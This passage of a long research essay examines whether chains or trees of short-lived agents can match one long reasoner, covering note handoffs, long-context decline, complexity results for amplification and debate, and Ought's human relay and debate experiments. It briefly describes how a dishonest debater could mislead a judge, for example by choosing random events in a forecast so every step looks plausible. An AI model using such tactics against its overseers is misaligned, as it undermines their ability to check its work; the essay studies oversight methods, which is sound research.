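Longer lives help less than the commenter hoped unless the notes are also very good. If *a* is still 0.1, scientists who live for a week can't get past about ten weeks of progress, so even 100,000 of them would not match one scientist's year. To do that, they would need *a* below about 1/52. The commenter's assumption that decades of work can be learned in two days puts *a* below 1/3,650. Good textbooks lower *a* some of the way toward that level in settled subjects. Condensing unfinished work is probably much harder, because nobody knows yet which findings will matter.

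With notes as good as the commenter assumed, ten-minute agents could accumulate 29,200 minutes of progress, or nearly three weeks, if they still needed only two minutes to understand the question. The case against very short-lived agents therefore depends heavily on c, the time needed to understand the question. If that takes fifteen minutes, a ten-minute agent contributes nothing, however good the notes on earlier progress are. Ought has put people in roughly this position by having them work in relays of ten minutes each.

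### Spreading the state over many agents

Christiano answered that no single agent has to absorb everything, because the group can hold a large state if each agent is responsible for a small part of it. In his example, a theory describes reality as the only thing that satisfies both constraints A and B. One agent represents A, another represents B, and the group can still pass the theory around and use it.

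He called it an open question whether this works. He asked sceptics for examples of something a person could do with knowledge in her own head that a group couldn't do with the same knowledge spread across its members. He also asked whether modern science had developed any understanding that many short-lived people couldn't hold collectively. He didn't expect to find examples in anything people can formalise, for the reasons he gave about calculus.

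By assumption, nobody can specialise in the alchemist's art, so Christiano's answer can't apply to it. The alchemist admits that real architecture is different, since one person can work on walls while another works on windows. Suppose the group's knowledge in the illustration above falls into 100 parts. If each new step draws on one part, every part can grow to 80 minutes, for a total of 8,000. If each step draws on two, an agent has to absorb both, so each part can grow to only 40 minutes and the total falls to 4,000. If each step draws on all 100, the total is back to 80. Christiano's answer therefore works better the fewer parts each step needs, and wide state is the case in which each step needs many.

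An agent also has to notice which parts belong together. A hundred parts make 4,950 pairs, which a large tree of agents can check one by one. In the house-hunting example, an agent who compared the full notes on shops with the full notes on crime could discover that the walk to the shops goes through the underpass where people get robbed. A reader of *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* suggested something similar about real fields of knowledge. A scholar may need to know only two branches of a field to carry ideas between them, but as the field splits, the number of such scholars has to grow with the square of the number of branches. Larger combinations are much harder to cover, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten parts out of a hundred, so the agents need some idea of where to look.

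### What the data processing inequality rules out

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use a theorem from information theory to argue that passing messages puts a group of agents at a disadvantage. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a group computes from C and passes on. The mutual information I(Y; C) is how many bits of uncertainty about Y are removed by learning C.

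Since the group computes M from C, somebody who already has C learns nothing more about Y by reading M. This means that

I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C).

The information in C and M together is also what M provides plus whatever C would add for somebody who had read only M:

I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M).

The last term can't be negative, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), which is the *data processing inequality*. The term I(Y; C | M) is the information about Y that is lost when the context C is passed through the messages M.

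Suppose a detective has four equally likely suspects, which is two bits of uncertainty. The case file identifies the thief, so it carries both bits. She tells a colleague only that the thief is left-handed, which is true of two suspects. Her message carries one bit, so the colleague's best guess will be right half the time.

Tran and Kiela then turn from information to error rates. An agent with the full context can write the same message itself and apply whatever rule the message's reader would have used, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher than the reader's.

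Passing context through messages limits agents when an answer depends on facts that one of them has to find. If an agent reads a thousand pages and leaves one crucial sentence out of its summary, agents that see only the summary can't recover that sentence, however many agents there are. Including pointers to the original pages reduces the danger, because a later agent can go back to them if it suspects that something is missing.

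The argument is much weaker when the question already determines the answer. The prime factors of RSA-2048 depend only on the number, so in the theorem's sense anybody who has the number has complete information about them. If a context and a message both contain the number, they carry equal information about the factors, and the inequality gives no reason to prefer either. People can't find the factors because the computation is too long. Tran and Kiela define the lowest possible error over every way of guessing, with no limit on computation, so the theorem doesn't predict how well an agent with a fixed number of tokens will do. A message listing the factors would add no information in this sense, but it would save its reader the long computation. Much of what agents in a question tree would tell one another is like this, including proofs, calculations and the consequences of a plan.

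The derivation also assumes that the group computes its messages M from the single agent's context C. If agents in a tree follow lines of thought that the single agent never tried, or open documents that it never read, M may no longer be a function of C. With unlimited time, the single agent could do all of that work itself. But the work would use up its budget, so the comparison again depends on how much computation each side gets.

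The argument is stronger against agents that take turns on the same chain of reasoning. A single agent with the same total budget can go through the same steps while keeping all the earlier work in its context. It can do worse only if having that work in context hurts its performance.

Tran and Kiela distinguish the full context from the *effective context*, the part an agent can still use after noise, distraction or missed passages. The theorem guarantees that the full context carries at least as much information as the messages, but the effective context may carry less. A detective who overlooks the crucial page in a 500-page file may do worse than a colleague who received one accurate sentence about that page. Tran and Kiela predicted that groups of agents would catch up as the single agent used its context less well. In their experiments, on questions that require combining several facts,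 the single agent mostly did at least as well as the groups.

### How much a long context hurts

Language models use long contexts badly, though how badly depends on the model and the task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reviews several tests. Modarressi and colleagues found that eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with short contexts. GPT-4o's score fell less than most, from 99.3 to 69.7. Hong and colleagues tested eighteen models and found that performance declined with length, though not equally on all tasks. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when a model had located the relevant passage. Sinha and colleagues found that, on long tasks, mistakes already in the context made further mistakes more likely.

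Anchan and Sen ran their own test on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. They gave it 100 six-operation arithmetic problems, preceded by up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The model got the arithmetic wrong 5.5% of the time with no extra text and 6% of the time with the most. The instructions at the start also asked for a final line in a particular format. The model always included this line when there was no extra text, but omitted it 25.5% of the time at the longest length, usually with the right number elsewhere in its answer. Whether length hurt performance therefore depends on whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure.

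The decline was far steeper when the model needed what was in its context. In a second task, it kept the running balance of a ledger in which some transactions referred to earlier ones. It got 2.7% of steps wrong when the context held fewer than 2,000 tokens, and 71% when the context held between 36,000 and 45,000. Some of the increase came from the limit on how long the model could reason at each step, which it hit more often as the ledger grew.

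The tests in the review date from 2025 or earlier, and gpt-oss-20b was never among the strongest models, so these figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Some of those can take in about a million tokens. But in another test that Anchan and Sen cite, Hsieh and colleagues found that most long-context models begin to fail well below their advertised context length.

Even the longest context eventually fills up. The software that runs an AI agent then usually replaces the older material with a summary, and the agent continues from that. A language model that works on one task for days is thus partly a series of short-lived agents that leave notes for one another. Sun and colleagues built a system that removes finished parts of a task from its context. Anchan and Sen describe this approach as decomposition without a second agent. No language model really matches the ideal of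 a long reasoner that keeps everything and uses all of it.

### The attention tax and the handoff tax

If long contexts hurt and messages lose information, the better arrangement depends on which costs more. Anchan and Sen published a model of this trade-off in October 2026. They treat a task as a chain of n steps that must all succeed. The task statement has x₀ tokens, and every step adds k tokens to the context. If a step fails with probability ε(x) when the context holds x tokens, its loss is

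g(x) = −log(1 − ε(x)),

which is close to the failure probability itself when that is small. Losses add up along the chain, and the chance that every step succeeds is e raised to minus the total.

A single agent carries everything with it, so its total loss is

g(x₀ + k) + g(x₀ + 2k) + … + g(x₀ + nk).

In the simplest team, each agent does one step and leaves a summary of s tokens for the next. Every handoff also costs h, the *handoff tax*. This is the harm done by working from a summary instead of the full history, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter context. The team's total loss is

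g(x₀ + k) + (n − 1) × [g(x₀ + s + k) + h].

Both sides may spend the same number of thinking tokens on each step. The *attention tax* at step t is the single agent's extra loss from having a longer context than a fresh agent, g(x₀ + tk) − g(x₀ + s + k).

If length has no effect on accuracy, the attention tax is zero, handoffs bring no benefit, and the single agent never does worse than the team. This matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion for an agent that uses its context perfectly. If the attention tax eventually rises above h, there is a single crossover length, and the team does better on every task at least that long.

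When the attention tax never rises above h, a team that hands over after every step can't beat the single agent. A team whose agents do several steps each may still win, because each handoff lets it avoid the attention tax on several steps. It wins on long enough tasks if the total tax avoided on those steps is greater than h. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a team whose agents do one step each never beats the single agent, while a team whose agents do two steps each always does on tasks of 28 steps or more.

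The paper's running example is a ledger with one transaction per step. The statement has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary has 300. The handoff tax is 0.02, and the loss is g(x) = 0.002 + 0.000005x. Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them.

A fresh agent's loss is 0.0105 per step, and the single agent's is 0.007 + 0.002t at step t. The attention tax is the difference, 0.002t − 0.0035, which first exceeds the handoff tax at step 12. The team doesn't lead overall at that point, because its earlier handoffs cost more than they saved. Over the whole task, the single agent's loss minus the team's is

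(n − 1) × (0.001n − 0.0215),

which becomes positive at 22 steps. One agent should therefore handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a team that hands over after every transaction does better on longer ones.

Handing over less often is better still. If λ is the rise in loss per extra token, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/λk), which is 4.5 here. The paper's formulas give these chances of completing the whole ledger without a mistake:

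| Transactions | Single agent | Team, one step each | Team, five steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

Even the best team usually fails at 100 transactions. Dividing the work helps because each agent stays nearly as accurate as it is with a short context, but small errors at every step still accumulate.

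Anchan and Sen tested the model by running gpt-oss-20b on computer-generated ledgers, with five transactions per agent in the team. To measure the handoff tax, they had gpt-oss-20b continue some ledgers twice, once from the full history and once from a note. It made fewer mistakes with the note, failing on 2.0% of steps compared with 5.2% with the full history. After correcting for length, they estimated a handoff tax of 0.036, with an uncertainty range of −0.10 to 0.18. They used this estimate and the single agent's error rates to predict a crossover at ten transactions.

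They then ran 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. With 20 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right on 49 ledgers and the team on 64. With 50 transactions the scores were 4 and 18, and with 100 they were 0 and 10. On a related measure that leaves out percentage fees, the model predicted every success rate to within nine percentage points. But the shortest ledgers were already past the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test whether the single agent wins on shorter ones. The team generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in notes, and about the same number on the longest.

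The ledger is close to the best case for notes. Each agent had instructions to write down the balance, every amount on hold and the last twelve transactions, and no transaction refers back more than twelve steps. A note that followed the instructions therefore contained everything the next agent could need, whether the ledger had 20 transactions or 100.

The handoff tax is constant in the model, but with wide state it would grow as the work went on, because each summary would have more to leave out. If the tax before step t in the running example were 0.02 + 0.002t instead of 0.02, it would exceed the attention tax at every step, and the team that hands over after each transaction would never catch up. A study of how the tax changes with the amount of earlier work would show more about Vaniver's scientist than the ledgers do, especially if the agents had to choose what to put in their notes.

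## Steps that must be done in order

When each step needs the results of the previous one, short-lived agents may have to wait for one another or repeat a great deal of work, even if their messages lose no information and no sub-question needs wider understanding. A toy problem shows how long the waiting takes and how much work is repeated.

### A row of cells

The task is to find what one particular cell in a long row holds after 20 steps. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and all the cells change at once at every step. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 110, a cell holding 0 copies its right-hand neighbour, and a cell holding 1 changes to 0 only if both neighbours also hold 1.

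In a question tree, the top agent asks three other agents what that cell and its two neighbours held after 19 steps, then applies the rule and answers with one bit. Each of those three agents asks other agents three questions about step 18, and so on down to the starting row, which any agent can look up. If the agents share nothing, the number of questions triples at each level and reaches 3²⁰, or 3,486,784,401, at the bottom. The answer depends on only 41 of the starting cells, so the agents look up the same cells repeatedly, including the middle one about 377 million times.

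Suppose instead that the agents write every answer in a shared table and check it before asking a question. They need one cell at step 20, three at step 19, five at step 18, and so on down to 41 in the starting row, which makes 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 41 = 441 distinct questions. For 40 steps, the table has 1,681 entries, while the bottom level of the tree has about 12 billion billion questions.

Even with the table, the steps must be done in order. Nobody can work out a cell at step 5 until three cells at step 4 are known, so the work takes 20 rounds in sequence. A long reasoner who writes out the rows applies the rule 400 times, which takes her 6 hours and 40 minutes at a minute each. With a table, 39 people could finish in about 20 minutes. The tree without a table could be just as fast, but it would need more than a billion people.

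Some rules have a shortcut. Suppose a cell becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of the three cells (itself and its two neighbors) hold 1. Its value after 16 steps then depends, by the same rule, on just three starting cells: its own and those 16 places to either side. This works for any power of two, with the distance equal to the number of steps. Since 20 is 16 + 4, the agents can compute 20 steps in two rounds from nine starting cells. Computer scientists don't expect a general shortcut for Rule 110, because its cells can run any computer program. The number of steps that must be done in order therefore depends on the problem, and an agent that sees only three bits would struggle to notice a shortcut.

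### Links between branches

Vaniver wanted "horizontal" links between branches that need each other's discoveries, whereas Christiano thought an agent could rerun the other branch. The cell example supports both views. The agent for cell 7 asks about cells 6, 7 and 8, and the agent for cell 8 asks about cells 7, 8 and 9, so they share two of their three questions. The shared table acts as a horizontal link between them. Without it, each branch repeats its neighbour's work and the answer is still right, as Christiano said, but the number of questions rises from 441 to billions.

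Rerunning adds relatively little work when branches seldom interact. If two scientists work separately for 20 days and swap results once, a tree in which each reruns the other's work does 80 days of work instead of 40. If they instead compare notes every evening, and each day's work depends on both sets of notes from the day before, the pair need 39 days of work to produce one scientist's result for day 20. A tree that reruns everything needs 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575 days. The engineers who had to explain things to each other constantly worked much more like the scientists who compare notes every evening.

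Distillation would avoid most of this repetition. In the cell example, a model would first learn to answer questions about step 1. An agent could then find a cell at step 2 by asking the model three of these questions, and the model would learn those answers too. After 20 rounds, it would answer questions about step 20. Each new answer takes three calls to the model, so the model serves the same purpose as the shared table.

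However, the rounds of training must still happen one after another. The model must also do 20 steps' worth of work in a single quick answer, for starting rows it has never seen. It might manage 20 steps, but a model with a fixed amount of computation per answer can't do this for every number of steps unless there is a shortcut. It could handle more steps by writing out the rows before answering, but then it would be reasoning at length.

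### What a tree can compute in principle

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, and R contains every problem that some program is certain to answer eventually.

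*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time program, assumes that the AI systems perform perfectly, and shows that debate can then solve any problem in PSPACE. It places amplification in the same class, provided that the tree has polynomial depth.

One worker can do the whole tree's work by following one branch at a time and erasing each question once she has answered it, so the paper she needs depends on the tree's depth. With the cells, she would ask billions of questions but never have more than about twenty unfinished ones on her sheet. Christiano had conceded that one person with unlimited time and paper could play every agent, and on this argument she would need little paper. The tree's power also depends on its depth. Irving (2019) notes in the slides *Safety at OpenAI* that amplification with a fixed number of levels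 gets no further than P.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, extended this analysis in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He first proved that the basic tree without pointers reaches PSPACE. In his proof, each agent receives the entire memory of a simulated computer, carries out one step and passes the updated memory on. The memory must fit into a message, which limits it to polynomial size.

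He soon found that this understated the tree's power. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, an agent finds the state of the simulated computer at a given step by asking about three memory cells at the previous step, much as in the row of cells. No agent receives the whole memory. A commenter on the first post had sketched the same proof, using questions of the form "Does cell x have value y at time t?"

These questions stay short even when they concern a very late step, since the step number 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. A tree that answered a question about that step would be 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, so the result goes beyond the polynomial-depth trees that Irving and his co-authors considered. The result also supports Christiano's idea of spreading a large state over many agents, at least for a state that formal rules describe completely.

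With pointers, an agent can handle a memory of any size while looking only at the part it needs, and the tree reaches R.

| Arrangement | Problems within reach | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One model that imitates the human | P | The human's own time |
| Tree of polynomial depth | PSPACE | The number of levels |
| Tree of any depth, without pointers | EXP | Step and cell numbers must fit into a question |
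| Tree of any depth, with pointers | R | The computation must end |

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so the arrangements he analysed could be stronger than he proved.

### What these results leave out

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". The proofs count a call to the model as a single step and assume the model's answer is correct. For EXP, this means assuming a model that can already report what the simulated computer will be doing at step 2¹⁰⁰.

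A commenter on Hubinger's first post objected that nobody can in practice build a machine that solves problems far outside P, so nobody can build the perfect model that the proofs assume. If the arguments for a scheme's safety also assume a perfect model, the commenter argued, they don't establish that any real system is safe. Hubinger accepted the gist of this, but he thought it meant only that researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

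P is also a poor description of what people can do. Another commenter pointed out that he could solve small cases of a logic problem that most researchers believe is outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, whereas a person with fifteen minutes has a fixed limit.

Placing a task in one of these classes also shows that a method exists without showing how to find it. Someone else commented under the post that a program printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes the same short time whatever its input, so the task is in P. Yet mathematicians needed more than three centuries to find the proof.

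The analysis so far also leaves out mistakes. Under the odd-number rule, a single wrong bit anywhere in the unshared tree reverses the final answer. About 1.7 billion agents in that tree combine other agents' answers. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake, there will be about 1.7 million mistakes, and the final answer will be right only if the number of mistakes is even. With a shared table, agents combine answers only 400 times, so there is a 67% chance that they make no mistakes. Rerunning branches therefore reduces accuracy as well as adding work, unless the agents check their answers at every level.

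The results show that a tree can carry out a long computation even when each question is small. But the agents in Hubinger's proofs only copy and update symbols, so his results don't address Yudkowsky's worry about people who blindly run a program.

### Checking a long chain by halves

An overseer often has to check an answer that an AI system has already found, which can take fewer rounds than finding it. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a long computation in which one debater, Alice, states the result at the end and at the halfway point. If the end result is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half that does. Alice then states the result halfway through that part, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. For the row of cells, 20 steps take five rounds of halving, and a million steps take 20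 rounds.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that on the order of log n queries by the judge are enough for any problem that debate can decide, where n is the size of the input.

Debate can also replace many rounds of comparison. In the house-hunting example, Cotra's clones needed thirteen rounds to compare 6,000 neighbourhoods in pairs. If the judge could reliably compare any two neighbourhoods, a debate would need only two statements. One debater would name the neighbourhood it claims is best, and the other would win by naming a better one.

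Someone must still do the sequential work, because the debaters must already know the results they are arguing about. Halving also works only when each step has one correct outcome. If a forecast involves chance, Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, and Bob can't point to any single step as false. This would matter for judging a plan whose effects depend on how people happen to react.

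### One long chain against many short ones

Language models can also spend more computation in sequence, by writing one long *chain of thought* (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), or in parallel, by writing many short ones whose answers a program combines. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, compared the two on a simple task. The model receives a shuffled list of the links in a network, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must say which destination is connected to the starting point.

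Their first theorem concerns an extreme case. One chain whose length is polynomial in the size of the network can always solve the task, but a majority vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing as the network grows. The proof relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption that certain very shallow circuits can't solve every problem that needs only a small amount of memory.

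The exponential gap in the paper's title comes from a simplified model of reasoning, in which each step can only look up the neighbours of one point in a network. If the network is two separate paths of 100 links each, a chain with 99 look-ups always finds the answer, while one with 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time.

A second network has a series of junctions, with a short route and a route twice as long between each junction and the next. A reasoner that can't see ahead has to guess which route is shorter. With slightly more look-ups than the long routes require, one chain almost always succeeds if there are enough junctions. With slightly more than a quarter fewer look-ups, it does barely better than chance, even though that is still more than the shortest path requires. The number of these shorter chains needed to reach two-thirds accuracy by majority vote grows exponentially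 with the number of junctions.

The experiments followed the same pattern. On the largest networks, small models trained to search systematically always found a valid route, while those trained to write only the shortest route never did. A random explorer would have a 1 in 768 chance of finding the shortest route on each attempt, so it would need about 1,770 attempts for a 90% chance of finding it. Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance on a small network, though they spent many of those tokens describing their approach.

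Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that the best mix of long and short chains may depend on the task, and that once each chain is long enough, parallel chains can use computation better than longer ones. They also have not proved that the limits of their simplified model apply to real language models.

Unlike these short chains, the agents in a question tree exchange messages. Each short chain in the experiments starts from the beginning and contributes only a finished answer or route. On the two paths, an agent could instead follow ten links, then tell the next agent where it stopped and which point it came from. Ten agents could then follow a hundred links with very short messages and no repeated work.

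Agents with a shared table could be faster than the long chain. They could record where following two links leads from each point, then combine those jumps into jumps of four links, then eight, doubling each round. A path of 1,000 links would take ten rounds. The theorems are therefore strong evidence against replacing a long reasoner with a vote among independent agents, but weak evidence against using a tree of agents that build on one another's work.

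### Agents that exchange messages

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses groups of language models that communicate. It divides an input of length N equally among w agents, which can send one another single tokens. It counts the total number of steps, the longest sequence of steps that must follow one another (a rough measure of elapsed time), and the number of messages.

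On any task, a single agent can simulate a whole group by taking each member's turn, so a group never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor. It can reduce the elapsed time, but only if the number of messages grows with the input. The proof assumes that the single agent's context can grow as long as necessary, and it doesn't account for any accuracy lost as a result.

The benefit of using more agents depends on the task. The table shows how each quantity grows, leaving out constant factors.

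| Task | Total work | Elapsed time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one stored fact | w | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking: follow a series of changes | N | N/w + log w | w |
| Multi-hop reasoning: combine k facts in a chain | wk | k | k |

Recall is easy to divide among agents. Each one searches its own part of the input, and the one that finds the fact reports it. The group can handle more material than one agent, but dividing the work doesn't reduce the number of steps that must be done in order.

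A group of agents can save a lot of time in state tracking, such as deciding whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of 1s. With 32 agents, each counts the 1s in its own 32 bits, and the group then combines the results in pairs over five rounds. This takes about 37 steps in sequence, compared with 1,024 for a single agent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that a given number of agents can't finish much faster.

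The trick works because each agent can summarise its part as one of two effects on any earlier total, leaving it unchanged or switching it between odd and even. This would be much harder with Rule 110. Suppose one team worked on steps 1 to 10 and another on steps 11 to 20. The second team's answer depends on 21 cells at step 10, so it would have to prepare for 2,097,152 possible combinations. Later agents can start early when the state they depend on is small, but they often have to wait when it is large.

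In the worst case, splitting multi-hop reasoning among agents saves no time. For example, no agent can look up the boss of George's friend until one of them has found out who the friend is. If different agents hold the facts, they need a message for each step, and adding agents doesn't reduce the number of steps. Much of an overseer's work may be like this, since an auditor often has to read one document to know which to request next.

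Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods on two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and compared each method with a majority vote among separate attempts. On recall, dividing the input worked better for long inputs, but voting was sometimes better for short ones. They suggest that on short inputs, agents that didn't have the fact may have made one up. On the odd-or-even task, combining results in pairs was consistently the most accurate method, and its lead grew with the length of the string. On multi-hop questions, passing each intermediate answer on to the other agents generally beat voting, especially with more hops, though voting sometimes won on the shortest questions, which had four hops.

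The results confirm that communication can achieve what voting can't, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues contrast them with the findings of Mirtaheri and colleagues. But a majority vote is a weaker baseline than one agent that spends the same number of tokens on a single long chain of reasoning. The researchers also programmed the division of work in advance, so the models never had to work out how to split a problem.

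## Experiments with people

In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had been reading Christiano's posts, proposed a game called relay programming, in which a team would solve a hard programming problem by email. Each player would have ten minutes to read the previous player's message, make some progress, and write a message for the next player. His example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The task was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes. He was 75% confident he could solve it alone in five hours, but doubted he would get far in ten minutes.

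Shlegeris suggested that the first player could list possible approaches, and later players could investigate them and write summaries. He thought the game would be impossible with ten-second turns and quite a bit easier with two-week turns. He also expected the slowdown to vary with the task. Building the visible part of a website in ten-minute turns might take less than twice as long as usual. But he thought that probably no number of copies of himself, working this way without translation tools, could translate a complicated English sentence into good French.

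### Ten minutes each

Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The first player received only the problem, and each later player also received everything written so far. A relay ended when a player found the answer Project Euler accepts. Ought (2018) counted 98 players, who took 281 turns on 40 problems and solved four of them. A later count gives 103 players and 48 hours of work.

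Goldhaber estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but nobody timed single players for a rigorous comparison. The result of four out of forty also makes the relays look worse than they were, because many stopped before a single player would have finished. Each problem received seven turns on average, or about 70 minutes, and fifteen received four turns or fewer.

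One of the four successes was Prize Strings, which players solved in three turns. The task is to count the 30-day attendance records in which a child is late at most once and never absent three days in a row. A program can build the records day by day, tracking only whether the child has been late and how many days in a row she has just missed. These six cases are easy to explain in a note.

The longest relay was on Pandigital Step Numbers. The task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The first player began with only this question, and later players made substantial progress on a program that used a row of yes-or-no marks to record which digits a number already contained. At some point a player wrote a line that wrongly marked the first digit as absent. None of the players who followed found the mistake in ten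 minutes, because the problem and the code had become too complex. The relay ended without an answer after the 41st player. The team had spent nearly seven hours on the problem, over four times the longest time that Goldhaber expected one person to need.

A simple test might have caught the mistake. The only ten-digit number that qualifies is 9876543210. A program that ignores the first digit would miss the 9 and count zero such numbers instead of one. Ought listed such tests as one of three strategies that seemed to help, along with spending part of a turn preparing for the next player and keeping a list of tasks that were ready to do.

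One player said that taking over a problem felt like returning to his own project after a break without good notes. Sometimes he understood the work so far and could continue it. At other times he found a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases he needed all of his ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left him a self-contained task. On one problem, the team needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which he could write without understanding the rest. Debugging was much harder to separate in this way, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

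Players developed some remedies themselves. They labelled their notes so that others could see what to skip, and on the problem Prime Triples Geometric Sequence they spent several turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. But most people needed several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of making as much direct progress as they could, and few stayed long enough to get good at it.

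Goldhaber concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on these problems than people working normally. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, so the ten-minute limit may not be why a relay failed. The relay also differed from a question tree because players worked one after another and each saw the whole problem.

### Reading a passage in pieces

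Ought tested trees with Mosaic, a web app that showed each participant one sub-question at a time. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

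A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. The group solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought was confident that they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time. Ought judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that these sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

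Ought thought that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and suggested instead limiting each piece of work to about 400 characters (around 70 words). That is still far more than low-bandwidth oversight would allow.

By 2019 Ought had switched from asking people to produce answers to asking them to judge answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives as reasons that judging is often easier, that experts can already answer many questions, and that splitting any interesting task had required extremely large trees of sub-questions. The change also brought the experiments closer to Cotra's narrower aim of evaluating an AI system's proposed actions.

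In the new game, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts again gave competing answers. A new judge then chose between those answers in the same way.

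These trees also became very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on one for over two months. They completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions, and the judge at the top still had no answer. Ought then let the two experts pick one branch to argue about and concede the rest to each other. This greatly reduces the work, but it settles the original question only if the answer depends on the branch they pick.

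Ought hoped that people playing the game would discover good ways to split questions. It found that many of their strategies worked only under the game's particular rules, and concluded that a few people needed to spend concentrated time devising better ones. This is a problem for the idea that short-lived agents can do everything, because devising good ways to split questions seemed to need sustained thought. It is less of a problem if someone can work out a procedure once and give it to every agent, as Shah proposed.

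### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most informative of these experiments, which used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. She then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the longest version, several subclaims supported the claim, and quotations supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

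Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged every step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments across three versions of each argument.

| What the judges evaluated | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
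|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Each step from quotations to subclaims to claim | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The 100% in the first row comes from only two accepted claims. With the longest arguments, the judges accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. The group could therefore detect many false claims without any member reading the review, but it also rejected most of the true ones.

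These figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. The rule in the last row in effect rejected an argument if any judge gave any step less than a 23% chance. Under another rule that Ought tried, 40% of the accepted claims were false and only 59% of all verdicts were correct. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on the weight given to the most sceptical judge. The experiment also did not show that longer arguments worked better than shorter ones, even though some judges of the longer arguments saw more text.

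Several of the wrong verdicts came from careful readers misled by short extracts. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The critic meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, since one of the film's characters had graduated from college. But the clues were spread over the review, which could be up to 5,000 characters long, and the opposing expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation.

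In another case, the judges accepted that a critic was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the critic was glad it was spreading, but not that he was glad because of the politics. He admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review stated what was missing from the argument.

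True claims failed for similar reasons. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing a film's scenes to show that it is experimental, and no short quotation has the same effect. Ought expected that larger trees would help, and so would rebuttals in the expert's own words. Such rebuttals should fix the Chinese example, because a single sentence could explain the gap. Larger trees might help with the scattered clues, but only if someone notices that the clues belong together.

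The choice of claims probably favoured the method, because Ought's own staff wrote them and were told to pick claims that suited short arguments. The experiment also treats the verdict of the person who read the whole review as correct by definition, so it can measure how closely the group matches that reader but not whether the group could do better.

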